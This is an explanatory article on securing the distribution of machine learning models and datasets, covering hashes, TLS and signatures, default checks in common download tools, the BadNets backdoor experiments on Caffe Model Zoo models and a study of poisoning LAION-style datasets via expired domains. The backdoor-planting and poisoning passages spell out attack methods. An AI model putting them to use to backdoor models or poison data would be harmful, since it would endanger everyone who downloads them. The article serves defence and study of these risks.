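# Integrity of the networks that distribute machine learning models, datasets and code: what secure hashes and encrypted connections guarantee

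## How models, data and code reach their users, and what hashes, encryption and signatures guarantee

Most people who use a machine learning model download it from a website that someone else runs, rather than training it themselves. Developers get their training data and most of their software the same way. An artefact is a file or set of files distributed in this way, such as a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, often tens or hundreds of gigabytes), a dataset, a software package, or the settings and templates that come with them. A distribution point is a server from which others download artefacts. The big distribution points for models and datasets are hubs, such as Hugging Face, Kaggle and ModelScope. For software they are package registries, such as PyPI for the programming language Python.

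A distribution network has integrity if users receive the same files that the author released. Engineers mainly use three techniques to ensure this. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, encrypts a connection and authenticates the server. A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a particular secret key approved a file. Each technique guarantees something specific, and people easily confuse these guarantees.

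### From the author to the loading program

A model's author trains it on a training machine, often a rented or shared cluster, where a program writes the weights to disk. For a software package, the equivalent is a build machine, which turns source code into the package. The author then logs in to an account at a hub and uploads the file. The hub stores it and passes copies to a content delivery network, a set of servers in many places that keeps files close to users. Package registries also have mirrors, which are servers where other organisations keep a copy of the collection. The user's download program fetches the file and writes it to disk, and a loading program reads it into memory and rebuilds the model.

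Hugging Face's hub delivers large files in pieces. Its repositories hold only small pointer files, while the large files sit in separate remote storage, according to *Xet*, the company's guide to its storage system. Each pointer file contains a format version and the large file's size and SHA-256 hash, as *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) explains. To fetch the weights, the download program requests a list of pieces from the storage service, which returns the list in order, along with short-lived web addresses on the delivery network. The program then downloads, unpacks and joins the pieces. The addresses carry a signature that authorises the program to fetch certain bytes but is not evidence of what those bytes contain.

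Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* requires the program to make one check as it joins the pieces: it must reject the file if the unpacked pieces do not have the expected length. This catches a truncated download, but not a deliberate change that keeps the length. Catching such a change requires comparing the finished file with the SHA-256 value in the pointer file. Hugging Face's command-line tool has a command, `hf cache verify`, that compares local files with the hub's checksums, but users have to know about it and run it themselves.

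An attacker can swap a sound artefact at any of these stages. For ordinary software, SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, a page from an industry framework for software security, lists a known example for each link in the chain. Intruders at the software company SolarWinds compromised the build platform and installed an implant that injected malicious behaviour during each build, so the product already contained it when it left the company. An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage bucket from which users of the testing tool Codecov downloaded directly. To demonstrate the risk from mirrors, a researcher ran them for several popular registries and could have served malicious packages from them. Users can also request the wrong package, as when an attacker uploaded one whose name resembled that of Browserify, a JavaScript tool.

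Attackers can tamper with models and datasets at the same points. In *Sentry*, a system that checks artefacts as they load, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) consider attackers who intercept a file in transit, alter it on the user's own storage, or have taken control of the hub. They also cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. The user's own disk deserves more attention than it tends to get, because Hugging Face's libraries share one central cache folder (Hugging Face, *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*), and an altered model there reaches every program that loads it.

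These attacks after release leave the author's own copy unchanged. Even if the author's weights are flawless and outside experts have audited them for months, the user may end up running a different file without noticing. Someone can plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and the altered file can have the same name and size as the original and answer ordinary questions just as well. An audit's findings apply to a download only if it is bit-for-bit identical to the audited file, and hashes are the standard way to establish that.

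### What a hash guarantees

A hash function H takes a file of any length and returns a value of fixed length, the hash or digest. With SHA-256 the value is 256 bits long, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same value, and a change to a single bit of the file gives an entirely different one. NIST's *Hash Functions*, from the US standards institute, sets out what a function must offer before anyone should rely on it for security:

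- Preimage resistance: given a randomly chosen value d, nobody can feasibly find an input x such that H(x) = d.
- Second-preimage resistance: given a file A, nobody can feasibly find a different file A′ such that H(A′) = H(A).
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different files x and y such that H(x) = H(y).

"Feasibly" can be quantified by counting evaluations of H. If SHA-256 has no weakness that an attacker can exploit, the only way to hit a given value is to try one input after another. Each has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching, so finding a preimage takes about 2²⁵⁶ evaluations. Finding a collision takes far fewer, because each new input can match any of the earlier ones. After k inputs there are about k²/2 pairs, and a match becomes likely once that number approaches 2²⁵⁶, which happens when k is around 2¹²⁸. (By the same arithmetic, 23 people are enough for an even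 chance of a shared birthday.) Finding a collision is still infeasible, because a machine that computed a billion billion hashes per second would need about ten trillion years to compute 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, hashes.

Second preimages are slightly easier to find for long files. NIST gives SHA-256's strength against this attack as 256 − L(M) bits, where L(M) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file. Weights of 100 gigabytes fill about 1.6 billion blocks, or roughly 2³⁰·⁵, so an attack would still take about 2²²⁵ operations, and the reduction makes no practical difference.

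An attacker who wants to replace a legitimate file needs a second preimage, a different file with the same hash, because the author has already fixed the original. Collisions matter when the attacker can write both files. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes an attacker who constructs a harmless file and a malicious one with the same hash under SHA-1, an older hash function, gets the harmless one through review, and then submits the malicious one. NIST puts the collision resistance of SHA-1 below 80 bits and has disallowed the function for digital signatures since the end of 2013.

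In *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026), a Python library that checks models before they load, the file's author records the hash d = H(A). The recipient of a candidate file A′ computes H(A′) and accepts the file only if the result equals d. Given the computation needed to find a different file with the same hash, equality means in practice that A′ and A are the same file.

Dhekne measured a median time of 0.032 seconds to check the hash of a 10 MiB file and 3.334 seconds for a 1 GiB file, a steady rate of about 307 MiB per second. At that rate, a file of 200 gigabytes, the maximum size that Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* recommends, would take around ten minutes. Gan and Ghodsi think users should ideally repeat the check every time they load a model, because an insider can alter it in storage at any moment, but they worry that such delays will lead people to skip the check. SHA-256 must process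 a file in order because each step needs the previous result. Gan and Ghodsi's system instead hashes blocks independently on a graphics processor and then combines the results. One design, which combines them as a tree, ran up to 269 times faster for models than their baseline on an ordinary processor.

The comparison has two inputs, the file and the hash d, and users tend to focus on the file. An attacker who can supply both doesn't need to break any cryptography. She picks a malicious file M, computes H(M) and posts both, which takes only one evaluation of H. Dhekne ran this attack as one of eight controlled scenarios. The library rejected the model when only the model had changed, but accepted the pair when both the model and the recorded hash had changed and the record was not authenticated.

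A hash is only as trustworthy as its source. A web page that loads a script from another company's server can state the hash it expects. Under W3C's *Subresource Integrity* (2025), a draft from the body that sets web standards, the browser refuses to run a script that does not match. Because the hash and the script come from different servers, an attacker has to control the page as well as the script. W3C warns that the page itself must arrive over a secure connection, because otherwise an attacker on the network can change the hash, or delete it so that the browser has nothing to check against.

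Users of models and packages can get the same separation by pinning, which means recording the exact hash or revision of an artefact once and refusing anything else later. Some ecosystems keep these records centrally. According to SLSA's *Mapping to real-world ecosystems*, the checksum database for the programming language Go guarantees that everyone who requests a given address receives the same artefact. This prevents an attacker from quietly giving one victim a different version, but if the version first recorded was malicious, everyone receives it.

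### What TLS guarantees

TLS protects a connection. Rescorla, in *RFC 9846*, the current text of the TLS 1.3 standard, promises that the client knows which server it is talking to, that only the two ends can read the data, and that nobody can modify the data without detection, even an attacker with complete control of the network. For public weights the secrecy matters little and the other two properties matter a great deal. A connection gets them in steps:

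1. Key agreement. The client and the server each make up a fresh secret and send the other a value computed from it. In the classic version, named after Diffie and Hellman, the client picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, the server picks b and sends gᵇ, and both can now compute gᵃᵇ. An eavesdropper sees gᵃ and gᵇ but cannot feasibly work out gᵃᵇ from them. Both sides derive encryption keys from the shared value.
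2. Certificate check. At this point the client shares a secret with somebody, possibly an attacker. The server therefore sends a certificate, a document that links its public key to its web address, and signs the whole exchange so far with the matching private key. Each side also sends a short code computed over all the messages, which exposes any tampering with the negotiation.
3. Authenticated encryption. The data then travels in records, each under encryption that also detects changes. If someone alters a record on the way, the check at the other end fails and the connection breaks off.

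Rescorla's standard lets the software that uses TLS decide how to interpret certificates. On the web, that software relies on certificate authorities, organisations that check that an applicant controls an address and then sign a certificate vouching that a key belongs to that address. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities that they accept. As a rule, any authority on the list can vouch for any address, so one careless authority puts all addresses at risk. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued a fraudulent certificate for Google's addresses, and someone used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran.

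Even with honest authorities, the guarantee covers a file only from when the named server reads it from disk until the user's machine decrypts it. If an attacker has put a malicious file on that disk, TLS delivers it intact. W3C notes that these mechanisms "authenticate only the server, not the content", and that anyone with access to the server, including an administrator, can change the content.

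TLS has two further limits. A file travels from author to user over several connections (author to hub, hub to delivery network, delivery network to user), each with its own TLS session, and between sessions it is stored on disks where TLS doesn't protect it. A certificate also identifies a server only by name, and the owner of a lookalike address can get a valid certificate for that address.

### What a signature adds

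To sign files, an author generates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The author hashes the file and uses the private key to compute a short value s, the signature, from the hash. Anyone with the public key can then hash the file they received and check s against the result. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce an s that passes. Gan and Ghodsi describe this procedure in Sigstore, a framework for signing software. Signing the hash avoids running a slow signing operation on 100 gigabytes of data. But a signature on one file is equally valid for any other file with the same hash, so signatures depend on the collision resistance of H.

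The user now needs to get the public key from a trustworthy place, and one key can serve for every release. WICG's *Signature-based Integrity*, a community draft, would add signatures to the browser mechanism above because they prove provenance, while a hash fixes known content, no matter who made it or where it came from. Scripts at a fixed address change often, and in WICG's experience keeping the hashes in every page up to date is close to impossible, whereas the key can stay the same.

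Pinning a key is more convenient than pinning a hash, but the user then accepts whatever the holder of the key signs, including future versions that nobody outside has seen, rather than a single file that somebody may have examined. If the key leaks, every page or program that pinned it has to change, and WICG concedes that its design offers no easy way to do that. WICG also recommends a separate key for each library, because with a shared key an attacker could serve one correctly signed library in place of another.

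A message authentication code serves a similar purpose to a signature but takes less computation and uses a single secret key that both sides share. Dhekne's library offers this as an option. It suits a team that passes models between its own machines, but with a public download every user would need the key to check the code and could also use it to forge one.

Integrity means that a downloaded file matches the reference version, which users can check with a hash from a reliable source. Authenticity means that the reference version came from the person or organisation the user has in mind, which users can check with a signature if they have the right public key.

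Freshness means that the file is the current version. Neither a hash stored alongside the file nor a signature establishes it. In another of Dhekne's scenarios, the attacker replaced a model with an older one that had its own valid authentication code, and the library accepted it. An attacker can benefit from this if the old version has a flaw that the author has since repaired. Remedies include version counters, trusted timestamps and transparency logs, which are public records that nobody can change without being detected.

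None of these tools can show that a model is harmless. A model that was malicious when its author computed the hash will pass every later check. It can do harm as soon as it is loaded, because several common file formats for Python models, including pickle, allow a file to run code while a program loads it. Dhekne's library therefore runs its checks before loading. A safer format prevents code from running during loading, but it does not remove backdoors in the weights.

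Checking a signature can detect an insider who alters a finished, signed model in storage, but not one who interferes with the training run, because the sabotaged model then receives a valid signature. Gan and Ghodsi attribute attacks like the sabotage at ByteDance to the lack of authenticity checks in machine learning systems. They are right about the first kind of insider but not the second, and their own threat model assumes that the signer is secure.

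### One download and four attackers

Suppose a hub offers a set of weights on an https page, with the SHA-256 value printed next to the download link. The link may lead to the hub's own servers or to a mirror. The table shows whether each defence, used alone, stops an attacker from passing off a different file. "Hash obtained independently" means a value that the author computed from the genuine file and that reached the user by a route outside the attacker's control, such as a printed paper or a colleague's earlier record. For the signature, the user already has the author's public key and refuses unsigned files.

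| Attacker controls | TLS | Hash from the same page | Hash obtained independently | Author's signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | Yes | Only if TLS protects the page | Yes | Yes, except for an old signed version |
| A mirror | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for an old signed version |
| The hub | No | No | Yes | Yes, except for an old signed version |
| The author's account | No | No | Yes for a version already on record, no help with a new one | Only if the attacker cannot use the signing key |

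The attacker on the network, such as one who controls a Wi-Fi router, has no valid certificate for the hub, so he cannot alter the page or the file unnoticed. He can still cut the connection, which no defence in the table prevents. The hash printed on the page adds little here, since it arrives over the same connection as the file.

The hash published on the hub protects users against a malicious mirror. TLS does not detect the attack, because the user's connection to the mirror is genuine, but the attacker does not control the hub and so cannot change the hash there. A hash taken from a page on the mirror gives no such protection, because the attacker could change it too.

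An attacker who controls the hub can replace both a file and its hash, and the user's browser will still show a secure connection and the hashes will still match. Tools that compare local files with the hub's current checksums, such as `hf cache verify`, can't detect this either. They find damaged downloads and tampering on the user's own disk, but they rely on the hub's checksums being correct. The attacker can also remove the author's signature, so the user has to require one. In a test where the verifier required authentication, Dhekne's library rejected an unsigned replacement for a signed model.

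An attacker who controls the author's account can upload a malicious file without breaking into anything else, because the hub accepts it like any other upload. According to Hugging Face's *xet documentation*, the uploader also supplies the pointer file containing the SHA-256 value, so the displayed hash matches the malicious file. Users who pinned the earlier version are safe as long as they keep using it, but anyone who wants the new release has no independent hash to compare, because the author never made that release.

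A signature protects users from an attacker who has taken over an author's account or laptop only if the signing key is somewhere the attacker cannot reach. Sigstore ties signatures to an online identity, which the signer proves by logging in, so authors don't have to guard a key for years. An attacker who also takes over that login can sign files as the author, but Sigstore's public log will then contain an entry that the real author can find and dispute.

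## The Caffe Model Zoo in 2017: published hashes that nobody checked

In 2017, developers often got ready-made image recognition models from the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page for users of Caffe, a program for building neural networks. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) called it the most popular repository of pretrained models, and examined how people found, downloaded and reused the models there and where an attacker could introduce a backdoored one.

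The Zoo listed 39 models, mostly for tasks such as recognising flowers, faces or car models. Most had a description page on GitHub, the code-sharing site that also hosted the wiki, with the model's name, a link to the weights and their SHA-1 hash. The weights were often too large for GitHub, so authors usually kept them on other servers. Caffe came with a script that read the description, downloaded the weights and checked the hash, and Gu and colleagues found that it did this correctly. The arrangement was sound in principle because the hash and the weights came from different servers, so an attacker who broke into the weights server could not also change the hash.

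Twenty-two of the description pages gave no hash. Users who bypassed the script by opening the link in a browser had to compare the hash themselves, and Gu and colleagues found one case that suggests few people did. The published hash for a model called Network in Network did not match the file behind the link. The page had 49 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Its revision history showed that the model's author had updated the hash once, but neither the old value nor the new one matched the file. The three researchers guessed that the author had later replaced the weights and forgotten to update the hash again.

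They concluded that users would probably not notice tampering even when it made the hash invalid. One model is limited evidence for this, and people may notice a problem without commenting on it. Still, anyone who ran Caffe's script on this model should have got an error, so either hardly anyone ran it, or those who did found a way around the error and told nobody. The mismatch may only mean that an author forgot to update the hash. But if this happens often, most mismatches are false alarms, and users who learn to ignore them will also ignore a real attack.

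### Where an attacker could replace a model

The easiest target that Gu and colleagues identified was the wiki. An attacker could edit it to add a backdoored model, or change an existing model's link to point to a description page he controlled. He would also write the hash that Caffe's script checked, so the model would pass in both cases. A hash check would catch a changed link only if the user had recorded the original model's hash before the attack.

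An attacker could also change the weights but not the description, either by breaking into the server that hosted them or, if that server used plain http, by altering the file in transit. A hash check stops both attacks if the description includes a hash and the user compares the file's hash with it. SHA-1's known weakness to collisions does not help the attacker here. Serving the weights over https would have prevented only the alteration in transit.

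A bad model could also spread beyond Caffe, because conversion scripts turned the Zoo's models into files for TensorFlow, Keras, Theano, Apple's Core ML and other frameworks. Conversion changes a file's bytes and therefore its hash, so someone who receives only the converted copy can't check it against the hash on the original description page.

Gu and colleagues recommended that users get models from trusted sources over channels that protect them in transit, and that repositories require digital signatures. Unlike the hash, a signature would have helped with the wiki, but only for users who already knew which author's key to expect.

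### Why a good test score does not establish where a model came from

A user who doesn't check the hash may feel safe after testing the model. Gu and colleagues built their attack to pass such a test. In their setup, the user has a validation set, a collection of labelled examples that the attacker has never seen, and accepts the model if its accuracy on them reaches some threshold a*. The attacker therefore needs a model that meets two conditions:

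- Its accuracy on the validation set is at least a*.
- On any input that contains the trigger, its answer differs from the one an honestly trained model would give.

The conditions don't conflict, because the user's examples do not contain the trigger. To find the backdoor by testing, the user would have to guess the trigger, and the attacker can choose almost anything.

An attacker can plant the backdoor without changing the network's design. The attacker copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them false labels and trains the network on the originals and copies together. In a first trial with handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of the image. Gu and colleagues trained 90 networks, one for each way of mislabeling one digit as another. Their error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of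 a network without the backdoor, and they gave the attacker's chosen answer for at least 99.9% of the images with the trigger.

The next experiment used 8,612 images of American roads to train networks to detect traffic signs and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the attacker wanted the network to classify any stop sign with the sticker on it as a speed limit. Gu and colleagues trained one network for each of three stickers.

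| Network | Average accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed the sign. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

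The averages don't show that the network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the network trained without a backdoor. A user who knew the second network's score for each type of sign might have become suspicious. But most people who download a model have no backdoor-free version to compare it with, and anyone who had one could compare the two files' hashes instead of testing them.

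Many users retrain a downloaded model for their own task, a practice called transfer learning. It was common by 2017, when a paper by Razavian and colleagues on reusing ready-made image networks had more than 1,300 citations. To test whether retraining removes a backdoor, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American signs and retrained it on clean images of Swedish signs, which come in five categories. They followed the usual method of keeping the early layers, which detect shapes, and training the last three from scratch.

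The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network retrained from an honest original. On signs with the sticker, it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the honest network. The backdoor had survived in a weaker form, which caused more mistakes but no longer produced the wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

The attacker could make the backdoor more damaging before publishing the model. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the American network that became active only when the sticker was present, and they multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by a factor k. With k = 20, the Swedish network's accuracy on signs with the sticker fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the network without the backdoor. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, so a stronger backdoor was easier to notice. With k = 100, accuracy was 30.8%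 on signs with the sticker and 59.4% on clean signs. They did not test retraining every layer, so it is unclear how much of the backdoor would survive that.

Retraining also changes the weights, so the new model no longer matches any published hash. Users have to check the hash when they download the original model.

### What download tools check today

When an author uploads new weights to Hugging Face's hub, the hub also creates a new pointer file with their SHA-256 hash. The author therefore can't replace a file and forget to update the hash, as apparently happened with Network in Network. The main problem now is that most of the common download tools still do not compare a file with its hash unless the user asks them to.

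As of version 1.31.0, from September 2026, Hugging Face's Python client compares the size of an ordinary download with the size the server reported, if it reported one, according to the company's release notes. *Solving Interrupted Downloads of Large Models on Hugging Face*, a thread on the company's forum, describes a failed check in which a user's download of the model DeepSeek-V3 stopped with the message "Consistency check failed" and the size the file should have had.

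A size check cannot detect the kind of backdoor that Gu and colleagues built. Their attack does not change the network's architecture, so the altered model has as many weights as the original. The two files are therefore the same size if they are stored in the same format and at the same precision.

For larger files, the client also uses a hash to request the list of pieces from the storage service. Someone must still compute the hash again from the bytes that arrive to verify them, even though requesting a file by its hash can give the impression that this check has already happened.

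PyTorch, the framework that many researchers use to build and run models, has a function that loads weights from a web address. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.hub*, as of April 2025, the option `check_hash` is off by default. The function doesn't check the size either, and uses the announced length only to draw a progress bar. A developer who turns the option on gets a limited check:

1. The function looks for a hash in the file's name. In `resnet18-5c106cde.pth`, for example, the part after the hyphen is the beginning of the file's SHA-256 value.
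2. If the name contains no such part, the function skips the comparison without a warning.
3. Otherwise it computes the SHA-256 value of the download and compares only as many digits as the name contains, usually eight.
4. If a file with that name is already in the local cache, the function loads it without any check.

Checking eight digits of a hash is enough to catch accidental errors but not a deliberate attack. Each digit has 16 possible values, so there are 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. An attacker can keep changing a few unimportant bits near the end of a malicious file until the first eight digits of its hash match the published ones. SHA-256 processes a file in order, so each attempt only requires recomputing the last step, and an ordinary computer can make 4.3 billion attempts in minutes.

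PyTorch seems to have made this check optional after an older version of the function required it. The older version's documentation, on the website of Caffe2 (a successor to Caffe that later became part of PyTorch), describes the same naming rule but lists no option for turning the check off.

TensorFlow, Google's framework, also leaves the decision to the developer. According to the documentation of its general download function, *tf.keras.utils.get_file*, the expected hash is empty by default, and the function verifies a file only if the developer supplies one. Posit, the company that publishes a version for the R language, warns about malicious downloads in its documentation and recommends supplying the hash if it is known. Developers who do so pin the file to a hash in their own code, but the function also works without one.

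Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, may be an exception. pkg.go.dev's *server* (2026), a listing of the functions in Ollama's server, includes one that computes SHA-256 values and another that downloads models. This does not establish that Ollama uses the first to check what the second downloads. Ollama's code has also used https by default since at least version 0.5.13, and it defines an error for plain http, which Gu and colleagues had listed as one way for an attacker to get in.

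| Tool | Default check | How to get a hash check | Source of the expected hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face client, version 1.31.0 | File size | Run `hf cache verify` afterwards | The hub |
| PyTorch, `load_state_dict_from_url` | None | Set `check_hash=True` | The file's name, usually eight digits |
| TensorFlow, `get_file` | No hash | Supply `file_hash` | The developer |

### Commands for checking after the download

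Hugging Face added the `hf cache verify` command in version 1.1.0 of its client, around November 2025. The command compares local files with the hub's checksums, and Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* explains that it works on the shared cache or any other folder. If a file does not match, the command prints the details and exits with an error code, so an automated process can stop before loading the model. Missing or extra files produce only a warning unless the user asks for an error.

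Users can also specify a revision by its identifier when downloading or verifying files. Later uploads then don't change which files they get, but the checksums still come from the hub.

The client comes with better evidence of its origin than most of the models people download with it. Hugging Face's PyPI page for version 2.2.0, from October 2026, gives each file's SHA-256 hash and an attestation, which is a signed statement of which publisher the file came from. PyPI has verified the attestation.

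Checks are optional partly because they are slow. In November 2024 the developers of Llama Stack, a toolkit for Meta's Llama models, added a command called `verify-download`. *Add a verify-download command to llama CLI (#457)* explains that the check is a separate step because hashing the largest model, with 405 billion weights, takes several minutes and the download is already slow enough. The developers were worried about files being corrupted as they are written to disk, and did not mention attackers.

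Many downloads can avoid the delay. When a developer turns on PyTorch's check, the function updates the hash with each 128-kilobyte block as it arrives, so it never has to read the file a second time. Hashing would keep up with a connection of one gigabit per second, which delivers at most 125 megabytes per second, less than half the speed at which Dhekne's library hashed files on an ordinary processor. This is harder for tools that fetch many pieces of a file at once, because the pieces can arrive out of order and SHA-256 has to process them in order. Those tools must either hold pieces back until their turn comes or read the finished file again. Reading it again also checks what is on the disk, which matters for the problem that worried Llama Stack's developers.

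## Image datasets distributed as lists of web links: the LAION poisoning study

The largest public image datasets of the early 2020s, such as LAION-400M and COYO-700M, are lists of web addresses with a caption for each. Every user downloads the images again from the websites that host them, so the publishers offered no single file that could be checked against a recorded hash, as a file of model weights can be. LAION-400M links to images on 5.6 million web domains, most of whose owners don't know that they supply training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that a stranger could cheaply take over some of these domains and send later users different images.

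### Why the datasets contain links instead of images

LAION, a nonprofit research organisation, built its dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Volunteers' computers found and downloaded the images that had a text description. They scored each image and its text with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture and a text match, and dropped the pairs that scored below 0.3. The list of addresses and captions came to 50 gigabytes, and a version with shrunken images came to 10 terabytes. Schuhmann (2021) explained in *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset* that LAION released the list but kept the images for internal use because of licensing.

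The next dataset had 5.8 billion links, and its size was also a problem. One full download took ten machines a week and filled 240 terabytes. The datasheet for *LAION-5B* does not guarantee that the linked images will continue to exist and offers no archive of them. LAION's *Questions, answered* says the organisation discarded the photos after scoring them.

Because LAION distributes links, someone who finds their own photo in the dataset can keep later users from getting it by persuading the website to delete it. But whoever controls an address also decides what later users receive. LAION filtered the pictures that its volunteers downloaded, and a user who follows the same links two years later may get pictures that were never filtered.

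### Split-view poisoning

Carlini and colleagues describe such a dataset as a set of pairs (urlᵢ, cᵢ), where cᵢ is the caption. The curator visits urlᵢ at time tᵢ and sees an image xᵢ. A user visits the same address at a later time tᵢ′ and receives xᵢ′, and nothing in the list ensures that the two images are the same. They call an attack on this gap split-view poisoning. In the version they studied, it works as follows:

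1. The curator finds a photo of an apple on a small website and records its address and caption.
2. The website's owner stops paying the registration fee, and the domain expires.
3. The attacker searches the public list for expired domains and buys those that host many images for little money, or those whose captions suit his purpose.
4. He sets up a server that returns a picture of his choice at the old address.
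5. A user's download program fetches this picture, attaches the caption about an apple and saves both for training.

TLS does not prevent this attack, because the attacker owns the domain. Carlini and colleagues obtained valid certificates for the expired domains they bought. A hash of the list does not help either, since the attacker never changes the list. LAION had published hashes with LAION-5B, but they covered the text of each address and caption, not the image.

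The researchers examined ten datasets, three of celebrities' faces and seven of captioned images, to find out how many images an attacker could replace. In May and August 2022, they used two data centres to look up every domain in the links, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was offering for sale, leaving out those that speculators already held. The table lists six of the ten datasets, and the values in its last two columns are minimums.

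| Dataset and year | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en, 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M, 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M, 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M), 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| FaceScrub, 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
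| PubFig, 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M was released while the study was under way, and on that day $1,000 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent almost a year collecting it, long enough for some of the earliest domains in it to expire.

At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M cost no more than $60 a year. For a dataset of 400 million images, that is 40,000 images at no more than about 0.15 cents each per year.

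### What an attacker could do with the images

The attacker cannot change the captions, so he has to find images whose captions already contain the words he needs. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this is enough by training a CLIP model on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten target words, such as "apple". For each word, they found 1,000 images that had the word in their captions and were hosted on domains that could be bought, and replaced them all with a single unrelated picture. The domains for all ten words would have cost at most $1,000. After training, the model gave the picture the intended wrong label in six of the ten cases.

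The researchers also tried to make the safety filter in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, block harmless pictures. The filter used CLIP to recognise explicit content. They paired each of ten harmless pictures with 1,000 captions that LAION had marked as unsafe, and the filter then flagged nine of the ten. Each attack used 0.00025% of the dataset, a fortieth of what $60 could buy, although an attacker who needs particular captions can't always choose the cheapest domains. The success rates are rough estimates because each attack used only one trained model and ten targets.

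The researchers found no sign that anyone had actually carried out this attack. They searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In CC-3M they found one, which belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M about 175 million images had changed within five months of the release, too many to inspect, so they sampled a few thousand domains. They found nothing malicious, but a sample of that size could easily miss a small attack.

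### Measuring who still downloads the images

Replacing images affects only people who download them afterwards, and by 2022 many laboratories already had their copies. To count new downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset: the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. From August 2022 they ran a server on these domains for a year and logged every request. The server returned a "not found" error each time, so no one received a poisoned image from it.

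About 15 million requests arrived each month, many from search engines and other web crawlers. The researchers counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it met two conditions:

- It requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one image from each of the six domains.
- At least half of its requests to these domains were for images in the dataset.

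A general web crawler would be unlikely to meet both. Many of the visitors also requested the images in the dataset's order, which is random, so they must have been working through its list. Over six months the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a talk about the study, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini told people who had recently downloaded one of these datasets that "you have trusted me not to poison you".

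The count may be too low, because someone who spreads a download over several internet addresses does not meet the first condition. Few people downloaded the billion-image datasets in full, but many smaller datasets consist of links taken from them and so include links to the same expired domains.

### What a hash check costs

The obvious defence is to add a hash to each entry in the list. The curator computes hᵢ = H(xᵢ) when collecting image xᵢ, and the user's program discards any download xᵢ′ for which H(xᵢ′) ≠ hᵢ. With SHA-256, the new owner of a domain could not feasibly find a different image that passes.

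Reviewers at the security conference that published the study in 2024 objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so reveals no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection, and that three more had appeared without hashes since they first released their paper. Both sides are right, but the reply matters more to anyone who uses these datasets. FaceScrub and PubFig, two small, old datasets, did publish hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them, and for PubFig the user had to start the check separately. Users of the Caffe Model Zoo had also neglected published hashes.

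There is also a good reason to leave the check out. Websites constantly resize, crop and compress their pictures again or add watermarks, and any such change gives the file a new hash. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of CC-3M from 2018, which they compared with a new download in 2023:

| CC-3M | Images |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online with the original hash | 1.1 million |

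A strict check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available, though possibly none of them were malicious. The loss should be smaller for a newer dataset, since its images have had less time to change. But a developer who discards more than half of the training data will certainly get a worse model, and nobody has yet observed the attack that the check guards against. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION made its hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

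By the time the study appeared in its final form, hashes of the images were available for six more of the ten datasets, in addition to FaceScrub and PubFig: LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B, CC-3M and its larger successor Conceptual 12M. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. The check is off by default in version 1.47.0, according to the program's PyPI page. With the default settings, the program computes and stores a SHA-256 hash of each image it receives but doesn't compare it with anything. The user can check the same copy against the stored hash later, but if the server sent a poisoned image, the stored hash is that of the poisoned image.

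Even with the check turned on, the changes it can detect depend on when the curator computed the hashes. LAION (2024) says it computed its hashes in March 2023, a year after releasing LAION-5B, in response to the study. It had not kept the original files, so it presumably downloaded the images again. If so, the hashes protect against changes after March 2023, but an image replaced before then has a valid hash.

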